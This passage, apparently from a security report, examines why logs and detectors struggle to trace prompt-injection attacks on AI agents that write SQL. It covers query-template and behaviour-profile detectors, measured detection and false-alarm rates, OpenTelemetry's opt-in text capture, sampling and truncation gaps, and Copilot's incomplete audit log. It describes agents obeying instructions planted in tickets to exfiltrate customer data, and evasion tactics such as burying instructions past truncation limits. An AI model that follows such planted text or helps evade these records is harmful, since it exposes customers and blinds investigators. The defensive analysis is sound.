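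PostgreSQL lets a connecting program give itself a name, but the field is optional and the database does not enforce it, according to Teleport's *PostgreSQL*. Teleport sells software that adds identity to database connections, so it has an interest in the problem, but pgAudit's own documentation supports the underlying claim that pgAudit identifies a user only by database account.

The database blogger flashdba, in *Your Database Doesn't Know What an Agent Is* (2026), argues that shared accounts were tolerable when programs were predictable. The log entry for a nightly billing job means little by itself, but the job's design documents explain what it does and why. An agent uses the same kind of account, but no document explains its individual queries. flashdba calls the resulting entries "technically complete and operationally useless" for tracing an action to a person, and contends that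 no change to the logging configuration would fix this. That is too strong a claim about the user's identity, which an application can record in a field such as Oracle's client identifier. It does hold for the instruction behind the command, because the standard log entries of both systems described here have no field for it.

### Comparing queries with an application's templates

Earlier detectors of SQL injection could rely on the fixed queries in a conventional application's source code and treat any other structure as suspect.

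Halfond and Orso (2005), in *AMNESIA*, built a tool on this principle for web applications written in Java. It works in four steps:

1. It scans the source code for hotspots, the places where the program sends a query to the database.
2. For each hotspot, it works out every string that the code could build there. It turns the result into a diagram of permitted sequences of SQL keywords and operators, with a placeholder wherever a user's value goes.
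3. It inserts a check in front of each hotspot.
4. While the application runs, the check splits each query into keywords, operators and values and follows them through the diagram. If the sequence does not fit, the tool blocks the query and reports it.

In their example, a login page builds `SELECT info FROM users WHERE login='doe' AND pass='xyz'`. An attacker who types `' OR 1=1 --` as the login produces `WHERE login='' OR 1=1 --`, which would return every user. The diagram permits only `AND` after the login value, so the tool blocks the query at `OR`. A user whose surname is Or does not trigger an alarm, because the tool parses the query as the database would and treats the name as a value.

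Halfond and Orso tested the tool on seven applications with a total of 271 hotspots. The attacks came from a student who had experience with commercial penetration tools but did not know how the technique worked. The tool stopped all 1,470 attacks and blocked none of the 3,500 legitimate requests.

The method's developers state that it assumes user input consists only of values and never legitimately adds SQL keywords to a query. They considered this reasonable in 2005 because applications that broke the rule were typically administration tools for a few trusted people on specific machines. A text-to-SQL application breaks it for every user. The line `cursor.execute(query)` in LangChain's agent contains no SQL keywords, so the diagram for that line would be a single placeholder for a value, and the tool would have to block every generated command. If a developer loosened the diagram to accept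 any SQL, the tool would allow every command, including one that steals the customer list.

Halfond and Orso also exclude attacks in which someone steals a user's session and sends ordinary queries with that user's rights. These queries contain no injected code, so the tool has nothing to detect. The attack on the shop resembles this case more than SQL injection, since the query was well formed and the account was allowed to run it.

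A developer can bring templates back by letting the model choose only among queries written in advance. *AMNESIA*'s method would then work again, and an attacker would have little to gain from the wording of the SQL. However, *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) points out that developers would have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. That may be acceptable for a support desk with a dozen routine lookups, but an analyst's assistant exists to answer questions nobody predicted. Attacks that change only the model's answer would still be possible with prewritten queries.

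### Profiles of normal behaviour

Another family of detectors learns what is normal from past queries. It needs no source code, so it looks better suited to generated commands.

Kamra, Terzi and Bertino (2007), in *Detecting anomalous access patterns in relational databases*, start from the audit log. They reduce each command to five items: its type, the tables and columns it returns, and the tables and columns in its conditions. In the coarsest of three versions, the last four are counts. The shop's queries on the `customers` table would look like this:

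| Query | Type | Tables returned | Columns returned | Tables in conditions | Columns in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: `id, name` for three customers | `SELECT` | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hostile: `id, name, email` for all customers | `SELECT` | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile and careful: `id, name, email` for three customers | `SELECT` | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The most detailed version records the names of the tables and columns, so it would include `email`. No version records values, so reading customer 301 looks the same as reading customer 999.

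Their detector assumes that the database gives each user a role, such as clerk or manager, with its own permissions. From past commands it estimates how often each role appears and how often a command from that role has each feature. For a new command, it picks the most probable role:

r* = argmax over r of p(r) · p(c | r) · p(P_R | r) · p(P_A | r) · p(S_R | r) · p(S_A | r)

Here r is a role, c is the type of command, P_R and P_A are the tables and columns returned, and S_R and S_A are the tables and columns in the conditions. Multiplying the terms assumes that the features are independent within a role, which is a simplification. The detector raises an alarm if r* differs from the role that sent the command. *PostgreSQL anomalous query detector* describes a Bayesian classifier that works this way inside PostgreSQL.

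With a shared account, the calculation cannot raise an alarm. If `support_app` is the only role, the maximum is always `support_app` and always matches, so an attacker can read any table the assistant can reach without triggering an alarm.

Kamra and colleagues also tested the method on 8,368 real commands from eight applications that used a database with 130 tables. They treated each application as a role and created anomalies by labeling normal commands with the wrong role. The detector missed few of these anomalies, but its false alarm rate was high, which they called a matter of concern. The eight applications are a fair model of a company that gives each of its assistants a different account, so false alarms could be a problem even with separate accounts.

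Another version of the detector, for databases without roles, groups similar commands into clusters and assigns each user to the cluster that contains most of that user's commands. An assistant that answers all kinds of questions would spread its commands over many clusters, so the detector would treat legitimate commands outside its assigned cluster as deviations.

A detector that profiles queries by their wording would also miss some changes that affect the result and raise false alarms over others that don't. Mathew, Petropoulos and colleagues (2010) illustrate both errors with a table of products in *A Data-Centric Approach to Insider Attack Detection in Database Systems*. A query for products that cost exactly 100 and weigh more than 80 uses the same tables and columns as one for products that cost more than 100 and weigh exactly 80, yet the two return very different rows. Adding the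 condition that the product's name is not empty makes the first query look different, but its result stays the same if every product has a name. Comparing queries by their meaning instead is computationally hard, and no general procedure exists for queries that involve negation.

One detector profiles the results that queries return. For each numerical column, it computes the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. For each text column, it counts the values and the distinct values. These figures form one fixed-length list per query, and the detector checks whether a new list falls near a user's earlier ones. On a real database of graduate admissions, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of masquerades, in which one user acts under another's account. It also performed well using only a fixed-size sample of the returned rows.

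One advantage of this approach for generated commands is that differently worded queries for the same question often return much the same data, so their profiles would be similar. But the detector needs the returned rows, which the audit log lacks, so it must run in or beside the database.

Mathew and colleagues argue that evading the detector is pointless for an insider, because he can do so only by fetching results similar to those he could have fetched legitimately. That holds when the profile belongs to one person. But the assistant serves all the shop's customers, so the normal results of `support_app` include details of every customer, in small portions. An attacker who takes three customers' email addresses at a time stays close to that profile and still gets data that no outsider should see.

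*Leveraging large language models for SQL behavior-based database intrusion detection* (2025) fine-tunes DistilBERT, a small language model, on SQL to detect departures from users' normal commands. It reports that such detectors are hard to build because data on real insider attacks is scarce and of poor quality.

### What still stands out

The log can still reveal an attack when the model does something outside the application's purpose. In the Supabase demonstration, Cursor read `integration_tokens`, a table of access keys that has no role in listing support tickets. An alarm on any read of that table by the assistant's account would have caught the attack, and would rarely go off by mistake. An alarm on `DROP TABLE` would work the same way for an assistant that only answers questions. To set these alarms, an operator must list the tables and commands the assistant never needs, and could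 use the same list to remove the permissions. The alarms are most useful where permissions are broader than they should be, or for showing that someone attempted an attack.

Row counts can help detect bulk theft. If the assistant normally reads a handful of customers per command, a read of 40,000 is conspicuous, though a manager's request for a newsletter list could produce a similar count. Teleport observes that slow, low-volume misuse is hard to distinguish from an agent's legitimate activity because agents' normal queries vary so widely. The insider who subtracts one regional tax total from another would produce row counts of one, which would not stand out.

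In a conventional system, the application already has its table names, so exploring the schema is a common sign of an intruder. Many agents explore the schema for every question, so exploration is suspicious only in applications whose middleware gives the model a fixed schema. The logs for those applications must include schema queries. PostgreSQL keeps its table descriptions in a catalog called `pg_catalog`. pgAudit logs commands that use only this catalog, but an administrator can turn that off to reduce noise from database tools, and the log would then lack a record of the exploration.

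Failed commands are also a weaker sign of an attack when an agent writes the queries. Oracle stores an error code with each audited action, and PostgreSQL's ordinary log records statements that fail. But an agent that misnames a column and tries again causes errors, as does an attacker who guesses at table names.

Sequences of commands contain more information than single ones. *DBMS Log Analytics for Detecting Insider Threats in Contemporary Organizations* models runs of consecutive queries. The shop's assistant might usually read tickets, then messages, then a few customer records. Reading all the customer records after the messages would be unusual, even if each command is common. But a detector must first know which commands belong together, and in a pooled log, the sequence on one connection mixes several people's requests, as the four commands from employees A and B did.

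A detector can be right that a query is unusual without showing why it was made. Kamra and colleagues give the example of a user who departs from routine to deal with an emergency. With conventional software, an auditor could ask that user, but when a language model writes the query, the person named in the web application's log may never have seen it.

### Detection rates for model-driven SQL attacks

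Motlagh, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Become Payloads*, measured a detector built for SQL attacks through a language model. Their test application uses GPT-4o to turn questions about flights into SQL for a MySQL database, and it connects as `root`, the administrator's account. The detector has three layers:

- The prompt filter searches the user's message for words such as `drop` and characters common in SQL injection.
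- The classifier, a version of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model that the researchers fine-tuned, judges whether the message is an attack.
- The SQL filter checks the generated command. It permits only certain characters and rejects commands that contain any of a list of words.

The tests covered five kinds of attack. Direct attacks contain SQL injection code. Completion attacks rely on the model's tendency to finish a text. Obfuscation attacks disguise the request. Ignore attacks tell the model to disregard its rules, and combination attacks mix an ordinary question with a hostile one. The table gives the share of attacks each combination of layers detected and its false-alarm rate on normal prompts.

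| | Prompt filter + classifier | Prompt filter + SQL filter | Classifier + SQL filter | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92.9% | 82.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Completion | 94.1% | 96.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Obfuscation | 85.0% | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Ignore | 97.0% | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Combination | 68.4% | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| False alarms | 4.86% | 2.16% | 2.70% | 4.86% |

Adding the prompt filter to the other two layers caught no additional attacks and raised the false alarm rate from 2.70 to 4.86 per cent. Used alone, the prompt filter detected no completion or obfuscation attacks. The SQL filter alone raised no false alarms but missed some direct attacks.

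These rates are hard to apply to an attack like the one on the shop because most of the test prompts are openly hostile. One is an instruction to override all filters and show the command that deletes the flight database, and another contains code for reading the server's password file. The researchers trained the classifier on conversations between travel agents and customers as normal examples and on SQL injection code as hostile ones, so it may have learned partly to distinguish code from conversation. Judging from the scores, the test also included only about 20 obfuscated prompts, and the best combinations missed one of them.

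In the shop, the prompt filter and the classifier would let the attack through because they would examine only the employee's harmless request. The SQL filter would also let it through, because `SELECT id, name, email FROM customers` contains none of its forbidden words.

The SQL filter would also cause trouble in other applications because it forbids words such as `join`, `group` and `by`, which SQL needs to combine tables and compute totals per category. A question about the average length of tracks in each music genre would be blocked or answered wrongly. The filter's false-alarm rate of zero comes from a test in which normal users apparently didn't ask such questions.

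Splunk's *SQL Injection* describes a commercial detector for text-to-SQL applications. A language model reads each generated query together with the question that led to it and labels the pair safe or dangerous. The signs of danger are known attack patterns, unauthorised changes, destructive commands and access to the server's files. A query counts as safe if it only reads data, follows a predictable structure and contains no known attack pattern. The theft of the shop's customer list meets those criteria. The detector could in principle use the question to flag a query that fetches every customer's email address for a summary of tickets, but Splunk's criteria don't include checking whether the query fits the question.

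Results from a related problem show how often detectors mistake harmless text for an attack. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) tests eight detectors on 249 cases of conventional web traffic, with no model-written SQL. One detector caught 113 of 117 attacks (96.6 per cent), but it also flagged 15 of 75 benign cases (20 per cent, with a confidence interval from 12.5 to 30.4 per cent) and 45 of 57 cases that resembled attacks but were not. Detectors based on language models generally had high detection rates and many false alarms, while Burp, an established security-testing tool, detected a fairly high share of attacks with no false alarms on the benign cases.

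### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

Suppose that 10 of the 100,000 commands that the shop's assistant runs each day are hostile, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of hostile commands and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day, it would raise:

- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alarms
- 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. In general, if p is the share of commands that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

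dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

With these numbers, it is 0.94 per cent. An analyst who spent three minutes on each alarm would need about 50 hours to check one day's alarms, and still could not settle most of them because the log lacks the information needed to tell the newsletter from the theft.

A detector that caught all 10 hostile commands would still raise 1,000 false alarms. When attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the share of attacks caught, as the next table shows for the same 95 per cent detection rate.

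| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 4.86% | 4,860 | 0.2% |
| 2.70% | 2,700 | 0.35% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 49% |

The top two rates in the table come from Motlagh and colleagues' detector. They measured false alarms per prompt, and one prompt can lead to several commands, so the shop would see fewer alarms than the table gives if it checked each request once. Still, only a tiny share of the alarms would be real unless attacks were much more common among requests than among commands. The detector's test results show the same effect on a small scale. The researchers mixed the attacks with between 20 and 180 normal prompts and calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. For obfuscated attacks, the classifier and SQL filter together scored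 97.4 with 20 normal prompts but 86.4 with 180. The shop has nearly 10,000 harmless commands for every hostile one.

Requiring two different checks to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. If a second detector had the same rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 9 true and 10 false alarms would remain each day. In practice, the mistakes would overlap. The manager's newsletter request reads an unusual number of rows, returns an unusual column and follows an unusual sequence, so three checks could all flag it.

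Testing a detector to this standard also takes far more harmless data than the published studies used. If a test of n harmless cases produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. *AMNESIA* raised none on 3,500 legitimate requests, so its true rate could be as high as 0.086 per cent, or 86 false alarms a day in the shop. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 harmless commands with no false alarms. The shop's assistant produces that many in about seven hours, but someone would have to verify that they were harmless.

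## Why the application's record of the model is usually incomplete

A trace from the middleware can record, in order, the employee's question, the text the model read and the command it wrote. With that record, investigators could resolve many alarms that they can't resolve from a database log alone. The most common standard for such traces has a place for all three, but by default it leaves out the text and keeps details such as the model's name and the length of the reply.

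### What OpenTelemetry includes by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common trace format, so that software from different makers can produce and read the same traces. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for attributes, the labelled values on a span. Instrumentation is the code that creates spans, usually a library that a developer adds to the application.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each attribute a requirement level. Instrumentation must include required attributes, and must include conditionally required ones when the stated condition holds. It should normally include recommended attributes, and it includes opt-in attributes only if the developer asks for them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for database client spans* covers the application's calls to its database. The table combines the two.

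| What an investigator might want | Attribute | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of operation, such as a chat or a tool call | `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required |
| Conversation that the call belongs to | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Conditionally required, when available |
| Model the application asked for | `gen_ai.request.model` | Conditionally required, if available |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
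| Length of the input and output | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Recommended |
| Developer's instructions to the model | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Opt-in |
| Messages sent to the model, including earlier tool results | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Opt-in |
| Model's reply | `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-in |
| Tools the model could choose from | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Opt-in |
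| Name of the tool that ran | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Arguments of the tool call, such as generated SQL | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-in |
| Result of the tool call, such as database rows | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in |
| Text of a document search | `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text` | Opt-in |
| Documents that the search returned | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Opt-in |
| SQL text that the application sent | `db.query.text` | Recommended, but often without its values |
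| Number of rows returned | `db.response.returned_rows` | Opt-in |

Nearly every attribute that could contain an attacker's words is opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also makes such attributes opt-in on the span that covers an agent's whole run.

The `gen_ai` attributes also have no field for the person who asked the question. The nearest is the conversation identifier, which instrumentation can fill in only when one is available, for example when the library it observes manages the chat history. If the application manages the history itself, its developers have to add the identifier.

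### The attack on the shop in a default trace

Suppose the online shop had turned on OpenTelemetry with default settings before the attack through the broken-lamp ticket. The trace of that run would look roughly like this:

```
invoke_agent support-assistant
├── chat {model}
├── execute_tool run_query
│   └── SELECT id, subject, customer_id FROM tickets
│       WHERE status = ? AND opened_on = CURRENT_DATE
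├── chat {model}
├── execute_tool run_query
│   └── SELECT ticket_id, body FROM messages WHERE ticket_id IN (?)
├── chat {model}
├── execute_tool run_query
│   └── SELECT id, name, email FROM customers
├── chat {model}
├── execute_tool post_reply
│   └── INSERT INTO messages (ticket_id, body) VALUES ($1, $2)
└── chat {model}
```

This record is more useful than the database log because it groups the four commands into one run and keeps them apart from other employees' requests. It also includes a call to `post_reply`, which would not appear in the trace from the harmless morning. The token counts might help too. A token is a word or part of a word, and a long customer list would raise both the input and output counts of the fourth model call, because the model reads the list and copies it into the reply. Stealing only three email addresses would barely change either count.

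An investigator still could not tell whether the run was an attack, because employees sometimes ask the assistant to answer a customer, and the trace contains neither the employee's question nor the paragraph in the ticket. It also lacks the ticket number, which the instrumentation replaced with a question mark in the second query.

That replacement follows from OpenTelemetry's rule for SQL text. When a query has placeholders, instrumentation should store its text unaltered and leave out the separate values unless someone opts in. When the values are inside the text, instrumentation should store the text by default only if it first removes sensitive data, for instance by replacing every number and string with `?`. OpenTelemetry's reasoning is that using placeholders signals that sensitive data will be passed separately.

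The rule for recording queries in traces suits conventional software, but it removes information needed to investigate generated commands. The trace keeps a developer's fixed query, which is already in the source code, but usually omits a generated command's values or the whole command. The instrumentation may also shorten `IN (?, ?, ?, ?)` to `IN (?)`, so a lookup of three customers and a lookup of three thousand have the same text. The row count would distinguish them, but it is opt-in. A database audit log with the full SQL can restore the values if someone can match its entries to the trace's spans, which requires the components to pass identifiers to each other.

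### Why the conventions leave the text out

Instructions, inputs and outputs are sensitive and often large, according to OpenTelemetry. Storing them in ordinary telemetry may cost too much, break regulations, or give engineers who only need to see performance data access to what users typed. Instrumentation should therefore not capture them by default, but should let users opt in. The document describes three patterns:

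- The default stores none of the text.
- Developers can put the text on the spans. This suits test systems, or cases where the volume is manageable and the telemetry store complies with any privacy rules that apply.
- Developers can put the text in separate storage and keep only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with a lot of telemetry or sensitive data, because the separate store can have its own access controls.

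These reasons are sound for diagnosing performance problems, which is what most telemetry is for. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* (2026) opens with an agent that has taken 45 seconds to answer a simple question. An engineer investigating that delay needs durations, token counts and the order of the steps, and can usually manage without the text. An investigator of a data theft mainly needs the text, so a team that turned on tracing for performance reasons may find after an attack that its detailed records don't include it.

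Separate storage is best for an investigation. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) claims that most production teams end up using it, but the company sells a telemetry database and gives no figures.

OpenTelemetry had not yet settled a common way to write the reference to the uploaded text on the span, and its document has a to-do note where the instructions should be, so each tool may do it differently. The code that uploads the text may also alter it first, for instance to remove personal data, and any copy that later goes on the span should have the same alterations. If that code deletes a customer's message as personal data, it may delete a planted instruction along with it.

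### A standard that is still changing

OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now only directs readers to the conventions' new repository, `semantic-conventions-genai`. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI applications, reports that the move came with version 1.42.0 of the core conventions in 2026. The core repository marks the old definitions as deprecated only because they have moved. The new repository labels the conventions "Development", so names and rules can still change. In May 2026, Greptime found no public date for a stable version.

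The table above shows the levels from shortly before the move, and at least one rule has since loosened. The earlier text advised against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a later list of the attributes, applies that advice only to the optional parts of each definition. It still warns about sensitive messages and allows them to be shortened.

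An older change matters more to someone searching old traces. Until version 1.37, the conventions stored a conversation as one event per message. That version replaced the events with the three attributes for instructions, input and output, and renamed `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. To avoid breaking existing systems, instrumentation that already used the older format should keep using it until a developer sets an environment variable, a configuration value that the program reads when it starts. Two applications in one company can therefore record the same facts under different names. A search for `gen_ai.input.messages` would return nothing from the older application, even if its developers had chosen to store every message.

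### Defaults in two tracing tools

VS Code Copilot, the coding assistant in Microsoft's code editor, can export its activity in OpenTelemetry's format. OpenTelemetry describes two settings, one that turns on the export and another that adds content. With only the first, the trace has model names, token counts and durations. With both, it also has the full prompts, system instructions, and tool definitions, arguments and results. Someone who sees traces arrive with only the first setting on could easily assume that the record is complete.

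Grafana Labs, which makes widely used monitoring software, sets different defaults within one product. Its plugins for coding agents send only the model, token usage, tool names and timing, and everything else stays on the developer's computer until someone opts in. Its software kit for developers who build their own applications captures system prompts and messages unaltered, but by default it does not capture the raw requests to the model provider or the raw responses.

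The difference would have mattered in the Supabase demonstration, where Cursor, one of the editors that Grafana's plugins support, followed instructions in a support ticket. With the default settings, the central record would have had the names and times of Cursor's tool calls, but the ticket's text and the SQL would have stayed on one person's machine. An application built with the developer kit would have sent the messages to the central store.

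Greptime considers the instrumentation for OpenAI's Python library the most mature for generative AI. It takes one line of code to install, but storing prompts and replies requires a further setting. Like the LangChain tracing service that the shop could use, it records this text only if someone chose to capture it before the attack.

### Sampling and truncation

Keeping every trace takes storage, so many operators keep only a sample. They often choose which traces to keep when the request starts. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that should be available at that moment for a model call: the kind of operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. These attributes don't depend on what the model will read or write.

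Suppose the shop keeps a random 10 per cent of its traces and suffers ten attacks, each in a single run. On average, it will have a trace of one attack, and there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 10) that it will have none. Attacks through a document index are harder to capture because one request adds the hostile document to the index and another has the model read it. If the shop samples those requests independently, it will have both traces for only 1 per cent of such attacks.

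Other systems wait until a request has finished, then keep its record if the request failed or ran slowly. This helps engineers, but a successful attack may be fast and free of errors, so its record is among the most likely to be discarded.

Code that uploads the text to separate storage can preserve it even when the sampler drops the span. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, instrumentation should call this code whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The code also receives the span, so it can save the trace's identifier next to the text. A developer who relies instead on the reference written on the span will lose that reference whenever the sampler drops the span.

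Truncation can leave only part of a text in the record. The conventions let instrumentation shorten or filter messages, and they warn that a model's input may exceed the size limits of the system that stores the traces. They also advise limiting the length of stored SQL. Agents' records are especially vulnerable to truncation because the middleware normally resends the whole conversation at each step, so the last model calls in a run have the longest inputs. A planted instruction has also had the most time to take effect by then.

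Software that shortens text often cuts off the end. An attacker can put the instruction after several paragraphs of ordinary complaint, so that the trace contains the complaint but not the instruction. The conventions suggest shortening individual messages while preserving their JSON structure. The shortened message is still valid JSON, so a reader may take it for the whole text unless the tool marks the cut, as pgAudit does with `<long param suppressed>`.

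A log can also contain text that the model never received. Some applications, including some that Pedro and colleagues' analysts attacked, shorten query results before the model reads them. If such an application logged the full results, an investigator could find hostile text in the part that was cut. OpenTelemetry's attribute avoids this error if the instrumentation follows its definition, which calls for the messages provided to the model, in the order the application sent them.

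### Retrieved text and search logs

The conventions provide for even less detail about a document search than about a model call. The attribute for returned documents is opt-in, and each entry needs only an identifier and a relevance score. An entry such as `doc_456` with a score of 0.87 shows that the model probably received that document, but not the text it contained. If the attacker or a well-meaning editor has since changed the document, the identifier leads to a different text.

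Logging the model's input messages fills most of this gap, because middleware that retrieves text normally puts it into the prompt. These logs may still be incomplete when the provider does the retrieval or keeps the conversation on its own servers, as some agent services do. The application may then send only the newest message, and its instrumentation cannot record text that never passed through the application.

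The search service can keep its own log, though an operator may have to switch it on. Snowflake's *Monitor Cortex Search requests* describes the search service of Snowflake, a company that runs databases in the cloud. An administrator must set a property called `REQUEST_LOGGING` to true, either when creating the search service or later. From then on, each request adds one row to an event table, with:

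- the text of the search and its parameters, such as the maximum number of results
- the user, role and session
- the name of the service, and the database and schema it belongs to
- a status code and the response time in milliseconds

Snowflake states that logging does not slow down searches, so the costs are for storing and querying the log. These rows are much better than no record, and the session can help connect a search to other activity, but with a shared account they would again not show which employee asked.

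The listed fields also omit the documents returned. The log could show that someone searched for "returns policy" and received a successful response, but not whether that response included the poisoned help page. An investigator could repeat the search, but the index is updated to match its source table. Snowflake's sample command creates a service with a target lag of one hour, so if someone corrected the page in the morning, the poisoned version could be gone from the results by the afternoon.

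### The copy held by the model provider

If the application kept no text, the company that runs the model may have the only remaining copy of what the model read and wrote.

How long the provider keeps this material depends on the provider, the product and the customer's contract. A customer with strict privacy requirements may have chosen a service that keeps nothing. The shop therefore needs to read its terms before an attack. Suppose the terms provide for deletion after 30 days, and the shop learns of the 6 October attack on 20 November, when customers complain of fraudulent emails that use their names. The provider will have deleted its copy two weeks earlier.

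A copy that still exists may be hard to use. The shop calls the model under its own account with the provider, so the provider's records may not identify the employee, just as the database records only `support_app`. The most useful key for finding a reply is its response identifier, a unique number that OpenTelemetry recommends storing. With it, the shop could ask the provider about one reply instead of a whole morning's traffic. Whether the provider would hand over the text depends on the contract.

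Records kept by other services also expire. Microsoft offers paid audit logs of employees' use of other companies' AI applications, and keeps them for 180 days once the customer turns the feature on. A hostile document can stay in an index for longer than that before a question retrieves it.

### Why running the prompt again is not a substitute

An investigator without a log might try to recreate the event by giving the model the same question. This also requires the assembled context, which default settings discard. The investigator can recover the prompt template from the application's source code if someone knows which version was running, but not the rows and documents that the model read.

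Even when given the same full context again, the model may write something different. Many applications let the model choose among likely words at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Some services accept a seed, a number that starts the random choices from the same point, but the conventions describe requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result". Pedro and colleagues' falsified-answer attack worked on the agent in only some runs, although they had set randomness to its minimum.

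A replay that shows nothing wrong is weak evidence that no attack took place. If a planted instruction works in 5 per cent of runs, there is a 36 per cent chance that it will fail in every one of 20 replays (0.95 to the power of 20). An investigator would need 59 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the attack at least once.

An application may request `gpt-4o` and get an answer from `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, and the same short name can later point to a newer version, so the conventions have separate attributes for the requested model and the one that answered. If the application stored only the short name, the investigator cannot tell which version to test, and the provider may have withdrawn that version.

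The data will also have changed since the attack. Tickets close, customers move, and the attacker may have edited the planted text. In an agent, each command depends on earlier results, so one missing ticket in the first query can change the commands that follow. A database backup can restore the tables as they stood on a certain day, but it won't include a paragraph that the attacker added and removed between two backups.

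Replays can also cause damage, because an agent connected to the live database could send the customer list to the attacker again. A safe replay gives the model stored tool results instead of running the tools, so it is possible only if someone saved those results.

If the context was saved, replays are still useful for testing an explanation. The investigator can run the model many times with and without the suspicious paragraph and compare how often it outputs a command requesting the customer list. A large difference would show that the paragraph can cause the command, but would not prove that it did so on 6 October, because only a record of that day's output can show what the model wrote.

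### Files missing from Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

Even a record that an operator has switched on can have gaps. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses a retrieval pipeline to answer questions from a company's own files, emails and chats. Microsoft runs the middleware and writes the audit log. When Copilot reads a file for a user, the log gets a `CopilotInteraction` entry that lists the files, rather than an ordinary entry for the user opening the file. If a file is missing from that list, the log can have no sign that anyone read it.

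Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes how Copilot left files out of its audit entries in 2025. Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, was trying to trigger audit entries to test a feature his company was developing when he noticed that Copilot sometimes returned the contents of a file that was missing from the entry. This could happen by chance, but he found that a user could also cause it deliberately, for any file. An employee about to leave for a competitor could have collected documents this way without any record of them in the log.

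| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Korman finds the gap and reports it to Microsoft |
| 7 July | Microsoft marks the report as "reproducing" |
| 10 July | Korman finds that Copilot's behaviour has already changed |
| 2 August | Microsoft tells him that a full fix will follow on 17 August |
| 14 August | Microsoft tells him that it does not plan to disclose the problem |
| 19 August | Korman publishes his account |

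Microsoft first said it would not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, because customers did not need to take any action. Korman replied that this was not Microsoft's published policy. The company then said the reason was that it had rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". Korman concedes that the second explanation matches the policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong. He argues that companies that must account for every access to medical or other sensitive data needed to know that their logs might be incomplete.

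That argument holds however many entries are missing. A customer can install a fix without knowing about it, but cannot allow for gaps in old logs without being told about them. Korman's claim that any company using Copilot before 18 August probably has an incomplete log is harder to assess. He found the problem by accident, which suggests that it was fairly common, but neither he nor Microsoft has given a rate. Customers can hardly measure it themselves, because the file list should also be empty when a question needs no file.

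The gap may also have lasted much longer than six weeks. Korman writes in an update that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed it a year earlier. Korman is the only source for the details of Microsoft's handling. The fix has some independent support from Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, which reports that, in a test on a single document, the audit record listed the files Copilot had reviewed.

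Microsoft now lists these among the properties of a Copilot audit record:

- for each file, email or other resource, its identifier, name, location and sensitivity label, whether Copilot read, created or changed it, and whether the action succeeded
- details of any policy that blocked or restricted the access
- a flag for each resource in which Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection
- an identifier for each prompt and reply, with a flag on prompts that attempted a jailbreak, meaning an attempt to get the model past its rules
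- the name, version and publisher of the model

The injection flag is useful because it identifies the document that contained the hostile text, which no database log can do. Its value depends on the detector, and a missing flag means only that the detector found nothing.

The listed properties do not include the text of the prompt or the reply. Office 365 IT Pros found the replies in a second set of records, which Microsoft keeps in the user's mailbox for compliance. The reply was encoded but easy to decode, and the same record listed the files Copilot had consulted. An investigator could therefore learn from these records alone which files Copilot read and what it told the user, but would need an earlier version of a file to see what it contained when Copilot read it.

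## Linking the prompt to the command it produced

Even if the shop had stored every prompt in full, someone would still have to work out which prompt led to which line of the database log. The two records come from different machines, and by default the only value they share is the time.

### Matching by time

At 09:12 on the morning of the attack, the assistant was running 20 commands a second. An investigator has to find the tool call that produced the database entry for the stolen customer list, stamped 09:12:51.630. The clocks on the two servers may disagree. The middleware may also have recorded when it sent the tool call, whereas the database recorded when it wrote the log entry, and the command may have waited for a free connection in between. If these differences leave an uncertainty of two seconds, any of 20 × 2 = 40 tool calls could be the source. At the assistant's average rate,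 the same window would contain two or three, so matching by timestamp is least reliable when the office is busy.

The SQL text, if the trace contains it, can narrow down which prompts could have produced a command. Few people ask for every customer's email address, so a command that retrieves them all would probably match only one prompt. But every employee who asks for a summary of today's tickets triggers the same first query. The later queries contain different ticket numbers, which a default trace replaces with placeholders. More accurate clocks would also help, although two commands can reach the database within a few milliseconds of each other.

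The more dependable methods make each component write down the same value.

### Passing a trace identifier through MCP

That value is usually a trace identifier in the W3C Trace Context format, a web standard. The format's main field is called `traceparent`, and a typical value looks like this:

```
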